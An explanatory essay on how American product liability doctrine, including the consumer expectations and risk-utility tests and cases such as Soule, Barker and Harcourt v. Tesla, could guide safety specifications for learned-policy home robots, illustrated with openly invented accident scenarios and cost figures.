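# Product liability law as a source of safety specifications for general-purpose robots

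## Background on learning robots, safety specifications and product liability

Product liability law lets people injured by a product recover compensation from the companies that made or sold it. In the United States it is mainly state law, which judges have developed case by case, and it applies after an injury. A general-purpose robot is sold to do many tasks in ordinary surroundings, including tasks its maker did not list. Such robots are beginning to enter homes, and a product liability litigator writing on Mondaq in 2026 saw no coherent U.S. regulatory framework for them. Their makers therefore decide largely for themselves how safe the robots need to be, and a jury may review that decision years later. Courts have established standards for deciding whether a product is defective, but it is unsettled whether an engineer can use those standards before anyone is hurt to decide what a robot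 must and must not do.

### How a learned policy runs a robot

Most of these machines run on a learned policy, a trained model that turns what a robot senses and is told into movements. The model, a neural network, takes camera images and the owner's instruction in ordinary words and computes what the arms, hands and legs or wheels should do in the next fraction of a second. The robot moves, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats. Figure 03, a humanoid from Figure AI, works this way. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors*, it takes spoken commands and runs on a "vision-language-action" model called Helix, and the company says it can handle stairs, tight corners and changing layouts.

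Engineers train such a policy rather than writing it line by line. They collect examples of the behaviour they want and adjust the network's parameters until its output resembles the examples. For Memo, a home robot from the start-up Sunday, the examples come from people who wear special gloves while they do chores in their own homes. Sacra's *1x technologies* describes how operators of 1X Technologies' humanoid, NEO, use virtual-reality headsets and haptic gloves to demonstrate tasks through the robot's cameras. The company then trains its models further on the recordings. A trained policy is a very large set of numbers, and engineers cannot tell from them how the robot will behave near a child, so they have to run the robot and watch.

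Conventional software sits between the policy and the motors. At 1X, a controller running 100 times a second converts the model's decisions into joint movements. It is designed for accurate motion and protects people only incidentally. Many robots also have a separate safety controller. This conventional program, often on its own hardware, limits speed and force or cuts the power regardless of what the policy commands. Engineers can read and test it in the usual way, but it relies on simple measurements such as speed, force and distance, which are not enough to identify most household dangers.

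The litigator's article on Mondaq describes a humanoid's design as a neural network that "rewrites itself" through contact with its surroundings, and questions whether anyone could then say which design a plaintiff is challenging. The article gives no source for the rewriting. Accounts of NEO suggest that it changes in discrete steps. Sacra describes further training on recorded demonstrations, and The Robot Report relayed 1X's promise that the robot's abilities would grow with every software update. If so, each version is a fixed file that the maker chose to release, could have tested beforehand, and can preserve for a court.

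Few of these robots are in daily use yet. In July 2026, Weave Robotics launched Isaac 1, a wheeled robot without fingers that folds laundry and tidies up, for $7,999 (Popa, 2026, *Weave Robotics Isaac 1*). It was available for preorder that month, at that price or for $449 a month (PYMNTS, 2026, *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*). 1X's NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026 (heise, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). Meanwhile, it was using robots from its new factory for its own testing, some of it in homes (The Next Web, *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*). Sunday planned to place Memo with 50 households late that year (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

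Human operators also control these robots remotely some of the time. Mondaq puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70 per cent, with a remote operator covering the rest. Liability for an injury during a remote session would probably depend on whether the operator was careless, and the learned policy might never come up.

### What a safety specification is

The older way of making a robot safe depended on knowing its motions in advance. An engineer programs a factory arm to follow a set path, so the engineer can list its permitted motions and draw the space it can reach. Safety then means keeping people out of that space. *Sophisticated Robots* (Hubbard, 2014) described the usual measures: give the robot little mobility, isolate it behind barriers, or make it stop when a person enters the danger zone. Hubbard also pointed out that a robot kept away from people cannot do much for them.

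Nobody can write such a list for a home robot. 1X advertises that NEO can generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios", and that versatility is most of what the buyer pays for. A fence doesn't work either, because the robot has to approach people for tasks such as bringing them a drink.

The maker needs a safety specification, which is a statement of what a robot must or must not do, precise enough that a test can show whether it is met. NEO's "no go" zones, which 1X presents as a privacy feature, come close to one. The owner marks part of the home, and the robot must never enter it. A tester can mark a room, give the robot a hundred errands that could lead it through the door, and record its position throughout to check whether it ever went in.

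"Do not hurt people" does not work as a specification. It leaves open whether a bump on the shin counts as hurt and what the robot should do when every available movement carries some risk. It sets no tolerable rate of failure, so a single bruise in a million hours would breach it, and no moving machine could comply. It also includes nothing that a robot can measure. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, has the same faults. Hubbard notes that Asimov used his laws as plot devices and that engineers do not design robots with them.

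Suppose a parent asks a home robot to make tea, which its maker never listed among its tasks. The robot finds the kettle, boils the water and starts carrying it across the kitchen. A toddler walks up, and the water spills and scalds the child. Every part of the robot was working as built, and no engineer had written an instruction for that situation.

A specification for this case might require that, whenever the robot carries an open vessel of liquid above 60 °C, the vessel stay at least one metre from any child in at least 999 of 1,000 staged approaches. These figures, like the accident, are invented. The specification is testable because it gives a triggering condition, a quantity to measure, a limit and a tolerated rate of failure. But it is probably wrong, because a toddler can cross a metre faster than a robot can back away with a full kettle, and the factory remedy of stopping dead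 may spill the water. A rule about lids might work better than one about distance. A simple safety controller could not enforce either rule, because the robot must first recognise a child and a vessel of hot water in the camera image, and in practice that also takes a learned model.

Engineers can settle much of this by experiment, but not why the limit should be one metre rather than two, or why one failure in a thousand is acceptable. Those are judgments about how much safety a maker owes other people, and courts make such judgments whenever they decide whether a product was defective.

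### Who sues, and what they must prove

In the tea case, the plaintiff would be the child, suing through a parent, even though the child bought nothing. In the nineteenth century, only someone who had a contract with the seller could sue. *MacPherson v. Buick* removed that barrier in the early twentieth century, so that a driver, and even a pedestrian struck by a defective car, could sue its manufacturer (Sharkey, 2024, *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). The possible defendants include the manufacturer, distributor, retailer and component suppliers.

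The child's lawyers could rely on negligence, strict liability, or both. To prove negligence, they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for instance by not testing the robot around small children and hot liquids as a careful company would have, and that this failure caused the burn. Under strict liability, which concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, they would have to show that the robot was defective when it left the seller's hands and that the defect caused the burn. The company would then be liable even if it had been careful. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, adopted this rule in 1965. According to Sharkey, courts reasoned that manufacturers are best placed to test and track their products, that they can spread losses through insurance or prices, and that an injured customer can seldom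 prove what went wrong inside a factory.

Strict liability differs most from negligence when a product has a manufacturing defect. In design and warning cases, most courts have gradually returned to asking whether the maker's choices were reasonable, so a "strict" claim can look much like a negligence claim. A robot maker's care therefore still matters a good deal, mainly as evidence that the resulting design was sensible.

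Scholars disagree about how the threat of such suits affects makers. Sharkey expects it to produce information, because a company that fears liability will test its products and keep monitoring them after sale. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), which discusses the developers of large AI models, argues that liability can also discourage a company from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands. Both effects are plausible for robots. A good designer would want a test report on toddlers and hot water, but it would also be among the first documents that an injured child's lawyers would demand.

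### The three kinds of defect

American courts sort defects into three kinds, and the evidence a plaintiff needs depends on the kind.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the design its maker intended. Sharkey's example is a soft-drink bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The equivalent in a robot would be a badly fitted wrist sensor that made one unit tilt the kettle. Liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict.

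A design defect is a fault in a product's design, so every unit built to that design shares it. Courts judge designs by what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, by weighing the design's risks and benefits against those of safer designs, or by some mixture of the two. Since the maker copies the same learned policy into every robot of a model, a policy that makes the robot carry boiling water past toddlers seems at first to be a design defect. Most of the difficulty in applying product liability to learned behaviour concerns this type of defect.

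A warning defect is missing or inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk. The parent might say that the manual did not mention hot liquids or children. According to the Mondaq article, this kind of claim may be the most immediately usable against home robots, because they have many limits that buyers do not know about, such as being unable to reliably tell a child from an adult.

The child's lawyers could plead all three at the outset, and probably would. They would then see which ones the robot's logs, its sensor data and the version of the model it was running could support.

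### Judge, jury and expert

The judge decides questions of law, including which test for a defect applies, which evidence the jury may hear, and whether the evidence is strong enough for a reasonable jury to find for the plaintiff. If it is, the jury decides what happened and whether the product was defective.

Expert witnesses explain technical questions that judges and juries can't work out alone. In the tea case, one expert might reconstruct the robot's path from its logs, and another might testify that a different training set or a container with a lid would have prevented the spill. Before admitting such testimony, a federal judge must find that it rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Many design claims fail at this point because the expert never tested the alternative design.

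This division of labour limits what a maker can learn from a verdict. Juries ordinarily give no reasons, so a maker whose robot was found defective would not learn whether one metre of clearance would have been enough. The finding would also bind only the parties, so a jury in another state could find for the maker over the same robot. Most suits settle without a finding. Appeal courts do publish reasons, and a designer hoping to extract a rule would look mainly to those.

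### Whether a model is a product

Strict liability applies to products. A robot is plainly a product because it is a physical machine that a company sells commercially, and courts generally treat the software inside a machine as part of the machine. It is less clear whether a model is a product when one company supplies it separately for another to put into its robots. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, published in 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things only when their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible personal property. Courts have also long excluded services from strict liability, and software can resemble either a product or a service.

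Courts have ruled both ways on whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk-scoring algorithm, which New Jersey judges used in deciding whom to release before trial, was not a product under that state's statute. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal trial court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed. It treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. That early ruling, on a motion to dismiss, binds no other court. Sharkey would replace the tangibility test with one that asks whether the thing exposes society to grave and widespread harm, which would cover AI models. She adds that a company supplying a model to others may be liable as the maker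 of a defective component.

The dispute over whether the model is a product matters less to the scalded child than it may seem, because the robot's maker is liable for the whole machine, including its model. It does matter if the maker is insolvent or abroad, because the child may then need to sue the model's supplier. If the model is not a product, the child's lawyers would have to prove that the supplier was negligent.

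The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has taken up these questions. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which its Council approved in October 2024, aims to set out principles, grounded in existing tort law, for assigning responsibility for harm that AI systems cause. Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan lead the drafting as reporters, and the participants include judges, practising lawyers, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project concentrates on bodily injury and property damage, the kinds of harm that robots cause. Geistfeld explained there that the institute chose principles over a restatement because there is too little case law to restate, and he named "the reasonably safe performance of AI systems" among the questions the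 principles could help resolve. Only members and participants can see the working documents, and even the finished principles will not be binding until a court adopts them.

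## The consumer expectations test

The older of the two main American tests for defective design depends on what buyers expect. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the 1965 rule on strict liability, covers unreasonably dangerous products. Under comment i, an official note to that section, a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the community's general knowledge of it would expect. According to the California Supreme Court's *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the original aim was to make clear that sugar, butter and liquor are not defective merely because they carry well-known health risks.

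In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the same court turned this idea into the first of two alternative tests. Under this test, a design is defective if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The reasoning came from warranty law, under which a company that puts a product on the market implies that the product will do its job safely. Barker's second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, so a company can be liable in California even if its product meets consumer expectations.

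The consumer expectations test can make a plaintiff's case much cheaper because jurors supply the standard from their own experience, so the plaintiff needs no expert to design a safer product. The maker also cannot defend itself with evidence that the design does more good than harm. By 1994, courts in Hawaii, Arizona, Ohio and Illinois recognised a similar pair of tests, while Michigan and Texas had rejected the expectations test.

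### Minimum safety assumptions

Terri Soule was driving a Camaro when a skidding car hit it near the left front wheel. The wheel collapsed backward into the floor under her feet, and both her ankles broke. The trial judge told the jurors that they could rely on consumer expectations, and they awarded her $1.65 million. General Motors then asked the California Supreme Court to abolish the test. It argued that the test is impossible to define, depends on unstable and often unreasonable opinions, and does not account for how little people know about the safety of complex products.

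The California Supreme Court kept the test but confined it to cases where users' everyday experience is enough to show that a design violated "minimum safety assumptions". Drivers have some such assumptions, but they have "no idea" how a car should perform in every foreseeable situation. They could not know how a wheel bracket should behave in an oblique collision at a disputed speed, so Soule's jury should have weighed only risks and benefits. She kept her award because the trial had focused on technical trade-offs anyway, so the mistake probably made no difference. The judge must now decide first whether the facts could support a finding based on common experience, and if they could not, the judge does not put the consumer expectations test to the jury.

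According to the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a plaintiff can get a consumer expectations claim to a jury in two main ways. One is to point to a familiar safety feature in a familiar setting. In the California Supreme Court's *Campbell v. General Motors Corp* (1982), a San Francisco bus turned sharply and threw a passenger to the floor. Most forward-facing seats had a grab bar in front of them, but hers did not. She called no expert and relied on her own testimony and photographs of the bus. The court held that this was enough because public transport is a matter of common experience. For a familiar product, a plaintiff generally needs to show only how she used it, how the injury happened, and which objective features of the product bear on its safety.

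The other way is to show an extreme failure. The examples in *Soule* are cars that explode while idling at a stoplight, lose their steering or brakes as they leave the dealership, or roll over and catch fire in a collision at two miles an hour. A juror can find such a car defective without knowing any engineering.

Lower courts have gone somewhat beyond these examples. They have applied the test to the placement of warning lights on a forklift and to a driver's seat that collapsed backward in a crash, but have refused to apply it to a rare side effect of a drug, a tyre whose tread separated, and how a car's roof performed in a rollover.

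Courts have disagreed about whether the test applies to air bags, and the disagreement matters for any new technology. In 1990, Mary Bresnahan rear-ended another car at low speed. Her air bag inflated and threw her arm against the windshield and its pillar, breaking her elbow. Chrysler argued that air bags were too new for consumers to have formed expectations about them. In *Bresnahan v. Chrysler* (1995), Justice Fukuto, writing for the Court of Appeal, rejected this argument. He reasoned that few people had experienced an air bag inflating, but the device was "highly publicized and by now commonplace", and an ordinary consumer could judge whether it should break a driver's elbow in a minor collision.

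Four years later, in *Pruitt v. General Motors Corp* (1999), another panel of the California Court of Appeal refused to follow that decision. An air bag had fractured the jaw of a 75-year-old driver in what she described as a low-speed collision. The judges reasoned that people don't see air bags inflate in everyday life, and that jurors needed experts to explain the trade-offs in their design. They would have allowed the test only for something like an air bag that inflates for no apparent reason at 65 miles an hour. Fukuto thought people could form expectations from a product's reputation, but the *Pruitt* judges wanted experience of the event itself, which few people will have for any serious robot accident.

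### Harcourt v. Tesla

Mallory Harcourt bought a Tesla Model X on 23 December 2018, when she was eight and a half months pregnant. Four days later, she parked in her driveway and took her two-year-old son out of his car seat. She left two doors open and her purse, with the key fob in it, inside the car. While she was setting up a changing pad in the garage, the boy climbed back in.

The Model X had no start button. With the fob inside, a driver could put the car in gear just by pressing the brake and moving a stalk beside the steering wheel. The car's logs showed that the boy pressed the brake, which closed the driver's door, then shifted into drive and pressed the accelerator. The car hit his mother at six or seven miles an hour and pinned her against a wall, breaking her leg and pelvis. Her daughter, born about a week later, was unhurt.

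Harcourt originally sued for negligence, breach of warranty, misrepresentation and strict liability. By the 2024 trial, she had dropped every claim except strict liability for a defective design. She also gave up the risk-benefit test and asked the judge to limit the evidence to consumer expectations. The appeal judges found this choice "somewhat surprising" and saw no explanation for it in the record. She may have wanted to keep out Tesla's evidence about the benefits of its design.

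After she presented her evidence, the trial judge ended the case without sending it to the jury. He said she "may be right" that the car was defective, but that the consumer expectations test could not establish it, for two reasons. First, she had not identified the features that made the car unsafe. Her lawyer said that a two-year-old should not be able to start a car, put it in gear and drive it, but the judge considered this too broad to describe the product's features. The lawyer conceded that the missing start button was a matter for the risk-benefit test.

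The judge's second reason was that ordinary consumers had no minimum expectations about a safety system as complicated as the car's, or about such an unusual misuse of it. If no single part was to blame, the claim had to be that the system as a whole had failed. That system included an optional PIN code for driving and software that slowed the car near obstacles and had activated during the accident.

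The California Court of Appeal affirmed the judgment in March 2026, holding that everyday experience gives consumers no commonly accepted assumptions about how a car should guard against a toddler who climbs in and drives it. Nothing had exploded, no safety device had failed, and Harcourt had not shown that consumers regard a start button as a safety feature. The court accepted that Americans may well expect a two-year-old to be unable to operate a car, but this was not enough. Almost every injury is unexpected, so a test based on surprise alone would make almost every product that hurt someone defective.

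The court did not decide whether the Model X was safe, because Harcourt had given up the other ways of proving a defect. The court published the opinion in April, which allows lawyers to cite it as precedent. One of the requests to publish came from the Product Liability Advisory Council, which had supported General Motors in both *Soule* and *Pruitt*.

### Three robot accidents

Suppose a home robot folding towels swings its arm out and breaks the nose of a guest sitting on the sofa. This is close to the car that explodes at a stoplight, and the guest could probably reach a jury with little more than an account of what happened. The jurors' unfamiliarity with robots might not matter. In *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), a dockboard, which bridges the gap between a loading dock and a truck, flew apart and injured a worker. The Court of Appeal thought that jurors who knew nothing about dockboards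 might reasonably say, "Whatever the user may have expected from that contraption, it certainly wasn't that." *Soule* may have narrowed that ruling, but an arm that hits someone for no reason still seems to fall within the limits *Soule* set.

The maker's best response would be to find a reason for the arm's movement. If the logs showed that the arm was reaching for a lamp the guest had knocked over, the dispute would be about how a robot should weigh catching a falling lamp against the safety of a person nearby, which nobody knows from everyday experience.

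The toddler scalded by the robot carrying tea has a harder case. The child's lawyers would say that every adult knows to keep boiling water away from small children, and that buyers expect a robot to do the same. A very similar argument failed in *Harcourt*, but the facts here are more favourable to the child. Nobody misused the robot, which was doing what the parent had asked, and hot drinks near toddlers are far more common than toddlers at the wheel. The lawyers might also argue that a lid on the vessel, like the grab bar in *Campbell*, was a familiar protection that was missing. Much would depend on how the judge described the accident. A robot pouring boiling water on a child sounds like an extreme failure, but a judge who had seen the logs and camera footage would probably describe a robot that misjudged a toddler's approach while balancing a full kettle, which sounds more like the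 wheel bracket in *Soule*.

In the third case, the owner asks the robot to lift an elderly relative out of the bath, and it grips him hard enough to crack a rib. No household has seen a robot do this. Jurors may know how a careful nurse would do it, but that doesn't tell them how safely this robot should. The judge would almost certainly leave the matter to the risk-benefit test, unless the result was as bizarre as the exploding dockboard. Yet the maker of a general-purpose robot most needs guidance on unlisted tasks.

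### Buyers and bystanders

The guest and the toddler can sue even though they did not buy the robot, but it is less clear whose expectations the jury should use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed this question in *Horst v. Deere & Co.* (2009), after a father mowing in reverse ran over his two-year-old son, who lost both feet. The mower normally stopped its blades in reverse, but the driver could override this with a switch. The family wanted the jury to consider what an ordinary bystander would expect.

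The court refused, holding that bystanders can recover only if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user or consumer would expect. The judges doubted that an "ordinary bystander" could be defined, because someone hurt by a combine harvester might be a neighbouring farmer or a city dweller who has no idea what it does. They also thought that manufacturers needed a predictable standard. They added that buyers expect products to be reasonably safe for other people too, and that jurors can take this into account. Wisconsin's Supreme Court kept the consumer-based test in 2022, when it interpreted a newer liability statute (Stafford Law's *Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2023)).

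This rule could work badly for visitors to a home with a robot. In *Horst*, the court acknowledged that a maker may avoid liability by making consumers aware of a danger. A buyer who has read that the robot cannot reliably tell a child from an adult will expect less of it than a neighbour who visits with a toddler. If the robot injures the toddler, the warning could therefore weaken the toddler's claim, even though the neighbour never saw it. California's courts may be more generous to visitors. The plaintiff in *Campbell* was a passenger, not the buyer of the bus, and the court referred to the expectations of "the general public as represented by the ordinary consumer".

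### Advertising, human shape and familiarity

A maker's advertising can raise consumers' expectations. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a Florida intersection at about 62 miles an hour while its driver looked for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. This was the first Autopilot case with a third-party victim, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

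The plaintiffs argued that the system's defects had led drivers to expect Autopilot to protect them from their own carelessness. The driver had thought of it as a copilot that would stop for obstacles. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) admitted expert evidence that the name gave drivers too much confidence. That evidence included an internal Tesla survey in which nearly seven per cent of respondents believed "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself. The judge allowed the design claim to go to trial, and the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. In February 2026 the judge refused to set aside the verdict (Claims Journal, 2026).

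It is hard to tell how much the expectations mattered, because Florida recognises both tests and the plaintiffs' experts also testified that Tesla should have monitored drivers' attention better and prevented them from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Still, the case suggests that if a 1X robot injures someone, a jury may hear about the company's promise of actions "across countless scenarios".

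A human shape may have a similar effect without any advertising. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran et al., 2025) argues from earlier research that lifelike features lead people to assume a robot has abilities it lacks, and that telling them the truth may not fully correct this. A robot with eyes and hands may seem able to notice a child and to understand that hot water burns. No court in these cases has decided whether an impression created by a product's shape counts as a consumer expectation.

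People may expect a humanoid to be capable without expecting it to be safe. *Robots in the City* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people judged how safe streets felt with robots on them, and 15 explained their judgments. One man thought that a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anyone but that a humanoid might malfunction. Another had seen a video of a humanoid thrashing "like a seizure" after it fell. These are a few comments from a small group, but they show that "expect" is ambiguous, because people can predict that a robot will lash out without finding that acceptable. If courts relied on predictions alone, a company with a reputation for dangerous robots would face a lower standard. California's courts partly avoid this problem by referring to "legitimate" assumptions and a hypothetical reasonable consumer. European law more directly bases the standard on what people are entitled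 to expect.

As people become familiar with robots, the test should cover more robot accidents, as it did for air bags in Fukuto's view. A policy that nobody could judge by common experience in 2026 might be judged that way ten years later, even if the company never changed it. But familiarity can also lower expectations. If everyone comes to know that home robots drop things, a dropped plate will be an expected harm, like the harm in butter.

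### Measuring what people expect

Most of the experiments concern cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews a 2020 experiment that compared automated and human drivers with equal safety records. Respondents wanted the automated system to be substantially safer than human drivers before they would accept it. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan connect such demands with algorithm aversion (distrust of decisions made by machines) and illusory superiority (people's tendency to overrate their own abilities). Drivers who think they are better than average see little benefit in a car that is only as safe as the average driver.

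If jurors felt the same way about robots, a robot that spilled tea as rarely as a careful parent might still disappoint them. But the results measure willingness to accept a technology, and only the minimum safety that people take for granted counts under *Soule*. The results therefore do not give a robot maker a figure to design to.

Two other studies offer methods that a maker could adapt. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) includes statements for participants to rate on a five-point scale before a robot attempts a household task. Among them are that they would feel comfortable with the robot doing the task in their own home and that they have enough information to assess its ability. The second statement is close to what a judge must decide under *Soule*. If most buyers say that they cannot assess how a robot will lift someone from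 a bath, they probably have no shared expectation for a jury to apply.

The other method could show whether buyers and bystanders have different expectations. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025) randomly assigned participants to imagine being either a passenger on a self-driving cart or a pedestrian near it, and had them rate how safe the cart's manoeuvres felt. A robot maker could run the same experiment with the roles of owner and guest.

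Such surveys would be more useful to designers than to trial lawyers. In California, experts may explain how a product failed, but they cannot testify about what ordinary consumers expect when the matter is within common knowledge. Under *Soule*, such testimony may be allowed when a product has a small, specialised group of users whose expectations jurors would not share. The first few hundred owners of home robots might be such a group.

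### The requirement for designers

A designer can turn this test into a list of events that should never happen, whatever task the robot is doing. The robot should not move after its owner has switched it off, strike a person sitting still in plain view, keep squeezing someone who is pulling away, or topple onto someone while standing idle. The specification should also cover whatever the maker's advertising promises. If a video shows the robot handing a cup to a child, engineers should test that action with child-sized dummies before the company releases the video.

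The courts have set no tolerated rate for such failures. Under *Soule*, a jury that learns a car exploded at a stoplight because of its design can find the design defective without considering how many other cars did not explode. Engineers need a rate to test against, but they would have to choose it themselves. The maker also cannot excuse such a failure by showing that the design is safer overall. Suppose an update to the learned policy halves the number of ordinary bumps but makes the arm swing violently once in a million hours. The company might be able to defend the update under the risk-benefit test, but not under the consumer expectations test.

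A separate safety controller can prevent many of these events without having to recognise a child or a kettle. A robot carrying a kettle near a toddler needs a different standard, because consumers have no settled expectation about whether it should stay one metre away or two.

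## The risk-utility test

The risk-utility test compares a design's risks and benefits with those of safer designs, so courts can apply it to questions such as how far a robot carrying a kettle should stay from a toddler. Jurors can hear evidence about the drawbacks of an extra metre of distance and how many burns it would prevent. The test grew out of negligence law, and lawyers still argue about how much the two differ.

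### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of that precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner was negligent if

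B < P × L.

Under the risk-utility test, a manufacturer should take a $10 precaution if it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50,000 injury, because the expected loss is $50. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so in practice the test compares the precaution's burden with the reduction in expected loss. The burden includes lost usefulness as well as money. Rothstein and Coleman (2022), in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*, give the example of a lawnmower sold without a safety guard, which may injure more people but is cheaper, lighter and easier to manoeuvre.

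### Wade's factors and *Barker*

Hand was judging an owner's conduct. In the 1960s John Wade, dean of Vanderbilt's law school, drew up seven factors for judging a product:

- its usefulness to the buyer and the public
- how likely it is to injure someone, and how seriously
- whether a safer substitute would meet the same need
- whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product useless or too expensive
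- whether users could avoid the danger by taking care
- how aware users are likely to be of the danger
- whether the maker could spread the loss through prices or insurance

Most of Wade's seven factors spell out Hand's three quantities in more detail. Loss spreading is different because it concerns who can best pay for an accident, not how safe the design is. Engineers still encounter much of this list in trade magazine articles such as Machine Design's *Reducing Risk in Product Liability*. Wade gave the factors no weights, so two juries could apply all seven to the same robot and disagree.

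California's version of the test comes from a lawsuit over an accident on a building site in 1970. Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped out, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His experts said the loader should have had outriggers (arms that brace a machine against the ground), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer's experts replied that the loader did not need outriggers on the terrain it was built for, and that a seat belt would slow an operator's escape.

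In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, the jury found for the maker, but the California Supreme Court reversed because the trial judge had defined a defect wrongly. The court's opinion (Tobriner, 1978) lists five factors that a jury may weigh: the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the mechanical feasibility of a safer design, the cost of that design, and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

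Tobriner also shifted the burden of proof. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Tobriner reasoned that evidence about feasibility and cost is technical and that the maker usually holds it. This reasoning applies fairly strongly to robots, because the maker has the training data, test results and rejected versions of the policy.

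The jury also judges the design in hindsight, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable.

### Section 2(b) and the division among the states

The Third Restatement of 1998 places more of the burden of proof on the plaintiff. To prove a design defective under section 2(b), the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Disappointed consumer expectations are relevant evidence but are not enough by themselves.

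Twerski and Henderson (2009), who drafted the section, explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that they put the Hand formula into plain words. An alternative design is the precaution that the maker did not take, and it must have been available at an acceptable cost.

Proving an alternative design can be difficult. In *Smith v. Louisville Ladder Co.* (2001), a federal appeals court applying Texas law overturned a verdict for the plaintiff because his expert had never evaluated the risks of the proposed design. For a robot that runs on a trained model, the expert would first have to establish what counts as an alternative design.

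Twerski and Henderson counted 25 jurisdictions that clearly required an alternative design. Louisiana, Mississippi, New Jersey, North Carolina and Texas require it by statute, and the rest, including Alabama, Georgia, Iowa and Michigan, by judicial decision. Some other states, such as California, recognise both the risk-utility and consumer expectations tests, and some weigh risks and benefits without requiring an alternative. Nevada's highest court still applied the consumer expectations test in 2017. Pennsylvania requires an alternative design in negligence claims but not in strict liability claims, according to the defence lawyer McConnell (2025).

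Illinois combines the risk-utility and consumer-expectations tests. In *Mikolajczyk v. Ford Motor Co.* (2008), its Supreme Court declined to adopt section 2(b) but held that if either side offers evidence of risks and benefits, the jury should weigh them and treat consumer expectations as one factor among several.

A child scalded by a robot would have to prove different things in different states. In California, the child's lawyers could show that the design caused the burn, and the maker would then have to justify the design. In Texas, they would lose unless an engineer could describe a safer design.

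### The tea robot in figures

Invented figures can show what the test would require of the robot that carries boiling water past a toddler. Suppose each robot lasts five years and there is one serious scald per 10,000 robot-years. The chance of a scald over one robot's life is then 5 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. If each scald causes a loss of $500,000, the expected harm is $250 per robot.

The maker considers two precautions. It could make the robot hold still, with the vessel level, whenever a person comes near. This would remove $200 of the expected harm and cost $100 per robot in parts and lost usefulness. Since $100 is less than $200, a robot without this precaution is defective. The maker could instead make the robot refuse to carry hot liquids at all. That would remove all $250 of the expected harm, but it would cost $600, mostly because owners want the robot to carry their tea, so the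 test does not require it.

The maker could not rely on a printed warning instead of making the robot hold still. Twerski, quoted by McConnell, says that in almost all states a maker cannot escape a design claim by warning about a danger it could reasonably have designed out.

A designer can use the same method to choose a distance. If holding still at one metre removes $200 of harm, and starting at two metres would remove another $20 but cost another $30 in interrupted work, one metre is enough. The method also implies a tolerable failure rate. The robot that holds still causes one scald per 50,000 robot-years, and that rate is acceptable only because no further precaution is worth its cost. If someone invents a cheap spill-proof kettle that the robot can use, the acceptable rate falls.

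All of this depends on the scald rate, which the maker of a new robot would not know. Suppose the true rate could be ten times lower or higher than the estimate.

| Serious scalds | Expected harm per robot | Harm removed by holding still (cost $100) | Harm removed by refusing hot liquids (cost $600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 robot-years | $25 | $20 | $25 |
| 1 per 10,000 robot-years | $250 | $200 | $250 |
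| 1 per 1,000 robot-years | $2,500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The test requires neither precaution at the lowest rate, but at the highest rate each is worth far more than it costs when compared with a robot that has no protection. However, a robot that already holds still has only $500 of expected harm left, and switching to refusal would cost $500 more, so the test favors neither design. The verdict on hot liquids could then depend on which robot the jury used for comparison.

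At the two lower rates, a thousand robots working in homes for a year would probably cause no scalds, so a first year without scalds would not show which rate is correct. The maker can still choose sensibly by averaging the three rates. If it considers them equally likely, the expected harm is $925 per robot, most of which comes from the highest rate. Holding still then removes $740 of that harm for $100, which is clearly worthwhile. Refusing hot liquids would remove the remaining $185 but cost another $500, so it is not worthwhile. Uncertainty about a rare, serious injury is therefore a reason to add cheap precautions, but it does not justify every expensive one.

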